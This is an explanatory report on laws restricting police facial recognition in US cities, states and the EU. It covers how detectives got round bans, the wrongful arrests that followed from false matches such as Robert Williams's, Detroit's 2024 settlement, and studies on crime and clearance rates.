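Vermont's restriction continues unless the legislature votes to end it, so police who want it lifted have to persuade lawmakers to act. Vermont's police also lost less than Virginia's did, because the state's motor vehicle department had already stopped running face searches on driving-licence photographs after the attorney general found in 2017 that they were illegal.

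In 2021, Vermont added a narrow exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Police must already have a picture of a victim or suspect, and may look for that face only in material they have lawfully seized in the same investigation. They can search thousands of files on a confiscated computer, for example, but not a database of the public. The exception may have made the restriction safer politically, because blocking these investigations would have been the hardest part to defend.

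Maine passed its law in 2021 without a dissenting vote in either chamber. An officer can ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau to run a search only with probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in a picture committed a serious crime, the same standard as for an arrest. The agencies must keep records of these requests, and people can sue over violations.

Massachusetts law is less strict. Since July 2021, police have generally needed a court order before asking the state police, the FBI or the motor vehicle registry to run a facial recognition search, except in an emergency. To get the order, they must show that the search would be relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. A state commission recommended a stricter standard in 2022, and lawmakers were still working on a bill in 2023.

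New Orleans and Virginia ended up with rules much like those that Maine and Massachusetts had started with. In all four places, police may run face searches in some investigations if they have grounds for doing so. Each new murder in New Orleans strengthened the police's case against the ban, while police in Maine didn't have to campaign for face searches in murder cases because they had never lost access to them.

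Maine's law may have lasted for reasons other than compromise. The state has few murders, and nobody there had to defend the law in a year as violent as New Orleans's 2022. San Francisco kept an outright ban through the same period. In late 2022, 65% of its voters said they felt less safe than in 2019, according to Coda Story, although murders in the city had fallen that year. The supervisors gave the police live access to private security cameras and left the ban alone. The police had given up little under the ban and could ask for other tools, so it has never faced a serious attempt at repeal.

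### Illinois and the lawyers

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, long before any of these laws. A company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint had gone bankrupt, and customers worried about who would buy its records. The law requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a person's fingerprints, iris scans or face measurements. It exempts government bodies, including the police.

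People can enforce the law themselves by suing the company that collected their data. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for the faces in users' photos.

The law, which concerns consent, also affected the police indirectly. In 2022, Clearview AI settled a lawsuit by the ACLU by agreeing not to sell its service to Illinois police for five years, even though lawmakers had not banned police from using it.

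Businesses lobbied against the act for years, but the most serious threat to it came from a court ruling in favor of the people suing. In 2023 the Illinois supreme court decided that White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, had broken the law separately with each scan. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In May 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award, no matter how many times a company had scanned them, but kept the consent requirement and the right to sue. The change took effect that August.

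The Illinois law is the only restriction in this group old enough to have lasted ten years. It has also survived a serious challenge, although the damages it allows are now much smaller. Unlike with the city bans, lawyers have a reason to defend it, because they earn money by enforcing it.

### The European Union's limits on live scanning

The European Union's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police since February 2025. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban, but national governments wanted exceptions and got three. Police may scan a public place in real time to find a missing person or a victim of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may do it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also look for a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

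A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused. Each exception applies only in member states that have passed a law permitting it. Without such a law, the ban applies in full, whereas California's restriction expired because lawmakers did not act.

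The act's limits are weaker for searches of recorded footage, which it treats as high-risk but does not ban. In 2025, Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, which showed how hard it is to separate these searches from live scanning. Civil liberties groups argued that if police search footage quickly enough, it affects a march in the same way as live scanning. The act is also too new to count as durable.

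The table compares the main restrictions.

| Jurisdiction | Year passed | Instrument | What was at stake for police | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | Ban | Little; a trial had ended in 2017 | No repeal reported |
| California | 2019 | Three-year moratorium on body-worn and handheld cameras | Little, except in San Diego | Expired in January 2023 |
| New Orleans | 2020 | Ban | Searches through the state police and FBI | Replaced by a list of permitted crimes in 2022 |
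| Vermont | 2020 | Moratorium until the legislature approves use | Little; licence searches had stopped in 2017 | No repeal reported; one exception added |
| Massachusetts | 2020 | Court order for searches | Searches of licence photographs | No repeal reported |
| Virginia | 2021 | Ban for local police | A shared regional system and Clearview AI | Replaced by rules in 2022 |
| Maine | 2021 | Ban with exceptions for serious crimes | Searches through other agencies | No repeal reported |
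| Illinois | 2008 | Consent rule and lawsuits against companies | Nothing directly | In force; damages limited in 2024 |
| European Union | 2024 | Ban on live police scanning, with three exceptions | Live scanning in public places | In force since February 2025 |

### Why new bans stopped

About 18 US cities had bans by the end of 2020, and five more passed them in 2021. But no city passed one in 2022 or the first half of 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, which counts slightly more bans than other tallies do.

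Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had campaigned for the Bay Area's surveillance laws, told Coda Story that people had stopped thinking about the long term. In 2019 they had worried about the end of anonymity in public, but by 2022 they were worried about stolen cars and looted shops. This change did not depend on a local rise in crime, since San Francisco's murder count was falling.

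Another likely reason is that campaigners were running out of cities with sympathetic councils and police forces that hardly used the technology. Rising crime made the remaining cities harder to persuade.

Matt Cagle, the ACLU lawyer who helped draft San Francisco's law, was more hopeful. He said in 2022 that far more local groups opposed government surveillance than five or ten years earlier, even though they had lost that year's votes. Others expected support for surveillance to fade when people felt safer. Murders fell sharply nationwide over the next three years, but the new campaigns of 2026 had more to do with the federal government's actions.

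### What brought the issue back in 2026

ICE and Customs and Border Protection now use a phone app to scan people's faces in the street and check their identity. People cannot refuse a scan, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, according to EPIC (2026). San Francisco's campaigners warned in 2019 of the risk to immigrants, who are now being scanned. City bans cannot stop federal agents from doing this.

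In February 2026, Democrats in Congress proposed a law banning the two agencies from using facial recognition. On 25 September, they also reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Congress had ignored the bill since the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal announced the first version in *Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2020). The bill would stop all federal agencies from identifying people by their faces, voices or gait until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also withhold some federal grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar rules, as IANS reported in *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

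In the 2026 version, the sponsors blame ICE and Customs and Border Protection by name. They still cite the finding that error rates can differ by a factor of 100 between racial groups, but they now object more to what the government does with a correct match. All the sponsors IANS named are Democrats or allied with them, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

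New York City's council is considering a ban on private use of facial recognition, like the one Portland, Oregon, passed in 2020. Councilmember Shahana Hanif's bill would stop shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public from identifying customers by their faces or other physical features. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. A separate bill would ban facial recognition in residential buildings.

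Hanif first introduced her bill in 2023, and it gained support in 2026 after Wegmans, a supermarket chain, put up signs in Manhattan telling customers it was collecting their biometric data. The campaign's main target is Madison Square Garden, whose owner has used facial recognition to turn away lawyers from firms suing the company. By 14 August the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, as Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*.

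The bill had majority support but did not get a vote. As of August, Council Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it, and in November S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, was still calling on the council to pass it.

Shops defend the technology as a way to catch repeat shoplifters. Hanif's supporters reply that immigration agents could get the data, whatever the shop collected it for, according to Guerrero (2026) in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*. Hanif acknowledged that the risk of leaked data leading to a deportation was still theoretical. Her bill can be seen partly as aimed at a proxy target, since New York can order a supermarket to stop scanning faces but cannot order ICE to. People also object to the arena's behaviour for its own sake.

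### San Diego switches off its plate readers

The biggest local vote of the autumn was about cameras that record licence plates, not facial recognition. On 16 November 2026, San Diego's council voted 7–0 to end its contract with Flock, the company that supplies the cameras. KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that the vote also covered the city's 500 smart streetlight cameras.

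A plate reader identifies a car, and the police can look up its owner. Many departments share the records from their Flock plate readers, so an officer in one city can find out where a car has been in another. In 2025, journalists at 404 Media found that local officers had searched these records for immigration agents. Cities including Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, stopped using Flock that year.

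Several San Diego council members changed their minds around the time a local officer came under suspicion of using the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, NBC 7 San Diego reported in *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Misuse by one officer is a different worry from immigration raids, but both concern what people can do with accurate records. The bias studies that dominated the 2019 debate have little bearing on a camera that reads number plates.

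Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* that Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the measure, though the council needs only six votes to override him. About ten years ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on cameras in streetlights. Public opposition ended that earlier programme, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reprint from the San Diego Union-Tribune. The city later bought new cameras. Ending a contract removes the cameras, but a future council can still sign a new contract.

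## Did police stop using facial recognition where it was banned?

Some detectives in cities with bans evaded them by asking colleagues elsewhere to run facial recognition searches. MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, found at least five such searches for police in San Francisco and at least 13 for police in Austin, Texas. The true totals are unknown.

### Five searches in San Francisco

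San Francisco's ban took effect on 15 July 2019. In a February 2023 letter to the supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) disclosed that two officers had since asked other agencies for face searches. In May 2020 one officer sent pictures from two robberies and an assault to a fusion centre like the one in Louisiana. In June 2021 the other sent pictures of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the five searches produced a match. The department had also circulated ordinary alerts about the stabbing, and an officer recognised the suspect ten days after the last search.

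Ignorance of the law may explain the 2020 requests, because the department held no training on it until that September, 14 months after it took effect. But ignorance is a poor excuse for the 2021 requests, because every member of the force had received a bulletin about the ban that January. Evan Sernoffsky, the department's spokesman, admitted to MacMillan that the requests broke the law. The city did not penalize the department, and Sernoffsky would not say whether the department had disciplined either officer.

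The letter covers only searches that officers asked for, but a police bulletin could also lead to a face search that nobody in the city had requested. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a picture of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the local fusion centre, ran it through face-matching software and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for this and that several officers had already recognised the man. Mike Sena, the centre's director, said that the city's ban did not bind his staff and that they ran a face search whenever they got an identification request, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*.

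Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly used bulletins this way because it gave them deniability. Sernoffsky called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The 2023 letter does not list the unsolicited match from 2020, which the ordinance required the department to log.

### Thirteen results for Austin

In June 2020 Austin's council barred city employees from using facial recognition or information obtained from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. But Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, had an account with Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers sent Leander's police at least six emails explicitly asking for face searches. Leander sent results in at least seven other cases, though it is unclear whether anyone had asked for them.

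One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name with each other. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said that Austin's robbery unit had recommended him. Clearview prohibits customers from sharing their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it said it would restrict the export of results, but the officer copied pictures into emails instead.

Some of these searches appeared to work. "That's him!" one Austin officer replied to a set of photographs, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed robbery. He said he was innocent, while prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a video. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorised the searches and that it was investigating.

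Austin's leaders were still working on enforcement in 2026. Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a draft resolution from February, would direct the city manager to write an ordinance that bans facial recognition, requires yearly reports on serious violations and provides for discipline.

### Why nobody knows the total

San Francisco's figure comes from the police department's own account of its violations. Austin's comes from public records requests and confidential sources, and it covers only one suburb that helped Austin police. A search that a detective arranged by phone, or with a different suburb, would probably be missing from both figures.

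Court files reveal little about whether police used facial recognition. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention face searches in their reports. Prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about the searches, because they treat a match as a lead and don't present it as evidence. In Miami, where the technology was legal, police used it to identify protesters but wrote in the arrest reports only that they had used "investigative means". Defence lawyers learned about the face searches from journalists.

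### What the wording lets through

Officers in San Francisco and Austin broke their cities' rules, but in other cities the law allowed some use. The Markup reviewed 17 bans in January 2021, and officials in six of the cities acknowledged that the police could still get matches from someone else's software.

| City | What police could still use, according to officials |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Systems run by other government bodies |
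| Boston | Matches from other agencies |
| Alameda, California | FBI searches, for example during a crime spree |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Matches from businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Matches from other police forces, but not from businesses |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | Matches from other agencies and from businesses |

Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councilman, voted for his city's law but called it "window dressing". He said the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and would continue to. A police spokesperson later told MacMillan that the department does not use the technology.

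Northampton's police chief thought the city's ban let officers use facial recognition matches made by others. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, pointing out that the ordinance forbids spending any city resources on facial recognition, including officers' time. He could find no exception in it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later compared 17 local bans to find the best version of each clause. The definition of facial recognition comes first, because a ban doesn't cover software that falls outside it. San Francisco's ban seems not to cover a program that guesses someone's mood or age from their face, because the program doesn't identify or verify them, though it may still need the supervisors' approval as surveillance technology. Boston's definition covers such a program because it includes capturing information about a person from their face. Oakland's also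 covers software that infers emotions or associations from someone's head or body.

EFF found that 12 of the 17 laws had no exemption for police who use another organisation's matches to investigate a crime. EFF thinks such exemptions invite gamesmanship, even if they are limited to unsolicited matches, as Boston's is. Berkeley's law forbids officers to request a match, whatever its source, and they must generally destroy any they receive by accident. The ban on requests applies even when a search fails. All five San Francisco searches found no match, so an officer there could have argued that he had obtained nothing, but the same requests would have broken Berkeley's law.

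Minneapolis bars evidence gathered in breach of its ban from court, which gives detectives much less reason to break it. But the rule only helps if the defence finds out that a search took place, and usually it doesn't. Police can also use a match to find a suspect and then build the case on other evidence, such as a tattoo. Lawyers then have to argue about whether the search taints that evidence.

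Cities differ in who can sue over a violation. Oakland treats any violation as an injury and lets anyone sue, and a person whose face the police searched can also claim damages. San Francisco lets only the people affected sue, which EFF considers a mistake because victims of a secret search are very hard to identify. EFF praises Brookline for disciplining employees who break the rules and Berkeley for protecting those who report violations.

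Better drafting would have closed the gaps in Pittsburgh's and Boston's laws. It would have helped less in San Francisco and Austin, where the laws already covered information from other agencies' searches but detectives asked for it anyway.

### Who checks on San Francisco's police?

San Francisco has nobody assigned to monitor whether departments obey its surveillance law, according to *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025). Each department reports the complaints made against it. One full-time employee administered the ordinance, while San Jose, a city of similar size, had four people and a part-timer working on privacy and AI.

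The auditors also found that the District Attorney and the Sheriff had used their exemption broadly, for 48 technologies between them, and listed facial recognition software as an example for both offices. The police gained an exemption too in March 2024, when the city's voters passed Proposition E, which loosened several rules on police surveillance. The auditors read it as allowing officers to use facial recognition on video from drones that are following a vehicle. This exception is narrow, but it weakens the oldest city ban without repealing it.

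Secure Justice, a watchdog run by Brian Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, has done most of the enforcement. It sued San Francisco in July 2024, alleging that the police had outsourced more searches than they admitted and had failed to submit 42 required policies on other surveillance tools. Hofer said the police had ignored every letter asking them to correct violations, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

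In October 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesman, proposed abolishing the right to sue under San Francisco's police surveillance law. He said this right encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits", according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025). Only the District Attorney, who works with the police, and the City Attorney, who represents them in court, could then have enforced the law. EFF objected that officials rarely have the resources to oversee other officials properly.

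In July 2026, the supervisors voted 7–4 to audit the city's use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, Mission Local (2026) reported. A violation of the ban could now go unnoticed for five years. The new schedule was part of a 362-page ordinance to trim the city's code, and the City Attorney's staff had used AI to find redundant rules for it. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties.

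### Federal agents with face-scanning phones

Minneapolis has one of the stricter bans, but federal agents still scanned faces there in early 2026, when ICE and Customs and Border Protection sent thousands of agents to Minnesota. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how their face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, searches several government databases. The city estimates that the whole operation led to 4,000 arrests, whether or not agents used a scan.

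Minneapolis could not ban federal agents from scanning faces. Its ban applies to the city's own employees, and under the US Constitution a city cannot regulate how federal agents carry out federal law. The rule about evidence doesn't help either, because a federal agent who scans a face has not violated the ordinance. A city can refuse to lend federal agents its officers, cameras and records, but a state can take away that choice, as Louisiana did with Act 399.

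Some bans explicitly allow federal agencies to use facial recognition. Portland, Oregon, lets organisations use it where they need it to comply with federal, state or local law. The Markup gives the example of border officers at the airport.

The federal government may also give local police access to the technology again. ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand local agencies (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already had access to an ICE app by June 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). In most cities with bans, a local officer who used such an app would be breaking the law. But opening an app is much easier than finding a colleague in the next suburb who is willing to run a search, and a scan in the street may leave no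 email for a journalist to request.

### Symbolic, or mostly obeyed?

One view is that the bans were, in Burgess's phrase, "window dressing". The opposite view is that police complied about as well as people comply with most laws, going from routine use of facial recognition to a handful of requests.

San Francisco is weak evidence for the second view because its police didn't routinely use facial recognition before the ban. Austin is also weak evidence. Grassroots Leadership's *Civil rights groups call for Austin to ban law enforcement's use* cites a BuzzFeed database that linked the city's police to between 11 and 50 Clearview searches. Those searches date from before the ban, and Clearview would not confirm the data. If the range is right, the 13 results known since then don't clearly show a fall in use.

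A low number of searches doesn't prove that police obeyed a ban, either. New Orleans police ran only 13 searches in nine months when the law allowed them, so detectives elsewhere may not have wanted to run many.

The better evidence comes from places where police had a working system. San Diego shut its system down because of California's moratorium, and departments around Washington, DC, gave up their shared one because of Virginia's ban. These restrictions were not purely symbolic, because they ended routine use, at least for a time.

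A detective who has to ask a colleague for a search can also do less than a department with its own software. He needs a picture, a particular suspect and a colleague willing to help, and he cannot scan crowds this way. New Orleans officers did get live alerts from Project NOLA, but that was after the city had replaced its ban with looser rules. So the bans probably did more to keep departments from building their own systems than to stop individual detectives from getting a search done.

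The agencies that run the searches could show how often that happens by publishing how many requests they get from each city. Maine already requires its agencies to keep such records.

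## Did the bans address the harms that prompted them?

Supporters of the bans worried that false matches could lead police to arrest innocent people, that those errors could fall mostly on Black people and women, and that accurate software could let the government track everyone in public. Banning local police from using the software addresses some of these harms better than others. Wrongful arrests are the best documented, because several of the people arrested have sued.

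### How Detroit police arrested Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes, wore a baseball cap and mostly had his back to the cameras, though a salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. Fifteen months later police arrested Robert Williams, who had been driving home from work outside the city at the time of the theft.

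The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives the fullest account of the case, but Williams's lawyers wrote it, so it presents only his side. Police records quoted in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* match it on the main steps.

The Detroit police did nothing for five months, until a detective picked a still from the security video in March 2019 and asked for a face search. The face was blurred, badly lit, turned away from the camera and partly hidden by the cap. The department had no policy on facial recognition yet, so it had no minimum standard for picture quality.

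The Michigan State Police ran the search. Their software used two companies' algorithms to compare the still with 49 million photographs, according to Criminal Legal News. It returned 243 candidates and ranked Williams ninth, according to Deadline Detroit's *'60 Minutes' Features Man Falsely Arrested by Detroit Police*. The matching photograph came from his expired driving licence. The state also had his current licence photograph, and somebody should have been suspicious when it did not come up as a likely match.

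Detroit police received a report that named Williams but gave no similarity score and listed none of the other candidates. It included a warning to detectives, in capital letters, that the match was only a lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

In April 2019 the department's intelligence unit began requiring an examiner to check the quality of each picture and a second examiner to review each match. Nobody applied these rules to old searches. Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May, relied on the match from March.

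Bussa tried to show photographs to staff at the Shinola shop, but the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court. In July he instead showed six photographs to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on video. A detective told her that facial recognition had already found a match. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams. She was in effect repeating the software's comparison with equally poor footage.

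Bussa requested an arrest warrant the same day. He reported a "hit" and an identification, but left out that the witness had not been in the shop and that the matching licence had expired. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no experience of investigations, approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it without receiving the video. In September the department stopped allowing face searches for non-violent thefts, but the warrant remained in force.

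On 9 January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail. When detectives showed him the still, he held it up next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest.

| Step | What went wrong | Rule that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | The face was blurred and partly hidden | A minimum quality for probe images |
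| Candidate list | Detectives got one name out of 243 and no score | Review by a second examiner; full results for the detective |
| Line-up | The witness had not seen the thief and knew about the match | No line-up without other evidence against the suspect |
| Warrant | The magistrate did not know how weak the evidence was | Disclosure of how police got the match and the identification |
| Arrest | Police used a warrant based on a search they no longer allowed | Review of open cases when the rules change |

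James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, said that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". He had a point, because a competent detective could have cleared Williams with a few phone calls. But Craig also estimated that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. A tool that inaccurate is safe only if detectives are careful every time they use it.

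A ban like Oakland's would have prevented the search in this case, because it forbids officers to ask another agency to run one. A law with Pittsburgh's exception for systems run by other government bodies would not have prevented it, since the state police ran the software.

### Fifteen known cases, and probably more

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (April 2026), Yu and Wessler counted 14 publicly known people whom US police had wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The count had risen to 15 by June, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). At least seven of the arrests followed line-ups that included a face the software had picked. In others, the only check was an officer's comparison of the two pictures.

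Police often ignored obvious evidence of innocence. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

The true number is higher than 15. Neither ACLU list includes Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a false match. Cases can take years to come out, and many defendants never learn that police used the software. According to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, Miami's police ran 2,500 searches over four years, leading to at least 186 arrests, but only 7% of the people arrested were told about the technology. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, said in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man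 wrongly accused of theft* that people charged after a match and a line-up often face great pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who did so would probably not be on either ACLU list.

None of the police forces on the list was under a ban when it made the arrest, but this is weak evidence that bans work. By a rough estimate, the cities with bans have about 2% of the US population, so we would expect them to account for none or one of the 15 cases even if bans made no difference.

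### The lawsuits of 2026

Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, sued in June after police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff had run a facial recognition search and reported a "93% match". Such a score measures only how similar two pictures are, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. The witness who picked Dillon's photograph had not seen the crime, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). His lawyers also allege that police didn't tell the court that a McDonald's employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that licence-plate readers had no record of Dillon's car nearby.

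Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million in September, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Fargo's police chief had learned only in March that the facial recognition match came from a neighbouring department's software, not the state's database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He then announced new rules for using the technology.

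The most important ruling so far came in November, when a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on an uncorroborated facial recognition match, and refused to shield the detective from liability at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

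In Reno, Nevada, a casino's own facial recognition system produced the match that led police to arrest Jason Killinger. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, joined his lawsuit in September (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*). The police department's liability may depend on how it trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

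Private searches like the casino's are a problem for bans because detectives can't obey a rule about face matches if they don't know that a lead came from one. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail because a bank's investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search. The police in Maryland who sought her arrest had not asked for the search. Yu and Wessler write that the bank's investigator told two of the three police forces only that someone had "recognized" her.

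### What Detroit agreed to in 2024

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that his lawyers describe in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). The police can still run face searches, but they can't put someone in a line-up based on a match alone. To get an arrest warrant, a detective needs independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and two supervisors must approve the request.

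The rule about line-ups matters most. A face search finds people who look like the suspect, so an innocent person it finds will usually look more like the suspect than the others in the line-up do. A witness who picks that person seems to confirm the match, but has often only noticed the same resemblance.

Other parts of the agreement address mistakes in Williams's case. Witnesses must view the photographs one at a time, without knowing about the match, and say how confident they are. Analysts must record the picture's quality and how many other photographs of the same person the search failed to return. That count would have exposed the problem with the expired licence. If prosecutors charge anyone, the police must give them these records. The department had to audit its cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about any arrest that was based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up.

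Detroit had tried weaker rules before the settlement. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the department adopted a policy requiring three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. Its officers still arrested Woodruff in February 2023. Three people could all approve the same bad match, so the settlement is stricter in requiring new evidence.

The ACLU's list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. That is encouraging, but Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become widely known, so it is too early to say that the rules have worked. They bind one police department, and a federal court can enforce them only until 2028. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

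### Why better algorithms have not ended wrongful arrests

Most of the algorithms NIST has tested show bias, but the most accurate ones in its latest tests perform almost equally well across demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

This progress helps only if the police use one of those products. The search in Williams's case used algorithms from Rank One and NEC. His lawyers point out that Rank One's two algorithms in NIST's 2019 study misidentified Black people far more often than white people, and that NEC submitted none for the tests of false matches. The study also used no surveillance video, the source of many police pictures.

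An unfiltered search returns lookalikes when the culprit isn't in the database, however good the algorithm is. A better algorithm searching more photographs will find closer lookalikes, who are more likely to fool a witness. Better software should make false matches rarer, but it may also make the remaining ones harder to spot.

The other cause is how detectives use the results. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police who treat a candidate as probable cause instead of investigating further. Reporters at Biometric Update, a trade publication with little reason to exaggerate the technology's failures, agree with the ACLU on this point.

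Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. As of 2024, six of the seven people the authorities had cleared were Black. The known cases now include more white people, among them Dillon and Kimberlee Williams. Biased software is one likely reason for the imbalance, and another is whom the police search for. If police mostly search for Black suspects, as they did in New Orleans, most false matches will be of Black people even when the software is equally accurate for everyone.

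A ban reduces these unequal errors by reducing searches. It doesn't address the reasons police suspect some groups more, and detectives without the software will rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. Williams's lawyers noted that the consultant who picked him out was white, which they listed among the factors that make a misidentification more likely.

### Does a ban prevent tracking?

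Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate. Rules about evidence do not address this objection, because the government can track people without arresting them.

A local ban stops a city's police from building a live system. It is hard to tell how much tracking this has prevented, because police in most cities without bans have not been caught using live recognition either. In New Orleans, officers began receiving live alerts only after the council lifted its ban. This single case suggests that some police forces will use live recognition once they can.

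Face searches have become routine where nobody limits them. Ban the Scan, a coalition that wants the technology banned in New York, says the city's police ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, which works out to at least 15 a day.

The bans also leave out many who might track people. They don't bind federal agents, and by June 2025 ICE had agreed to contracts worth at least $3.6 million with Clearview AI, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Most don't cover businesses. Ban the Scan supports a state bill for police and separate ones for landlords, schools and places open to the public, which a ban on police use alone would miss.

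### What happened to crime?

If facial recognition helps the police catch criminals, a ban should make policing less effective. Three studies have looked for an effect on crime or the number of cases solved, and their results conflict.

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because these cities adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime where police had adopted it with the change over the same period where police had not. They found that adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and felony violence, without a rise in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

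Cities choose when to adopt face-matching software, which weakens the study. A police force that buys it early may also be buying cameras and hiring analysts, and the study could mistake their effects for those of the software. The reductions were largest in the cities that adopted the software first. The researchers suggest that the benefits grow over time, which is plausible, but those cities also started with the least accurate software. The study measures what happened when police gained the technology, and a ban may not have the opposite effect.

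In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found that clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans, and by about the same amount for every race and for both sexes. They see this as a challenge to the idea that the technology is biased. But an even fall in clearances doesn't show that false matches were spread evenly across those groups. Police usually clear a crime by arresting and charging someone, so even a wrongful arrest like that of Robert Williams could have counted as a clearance.

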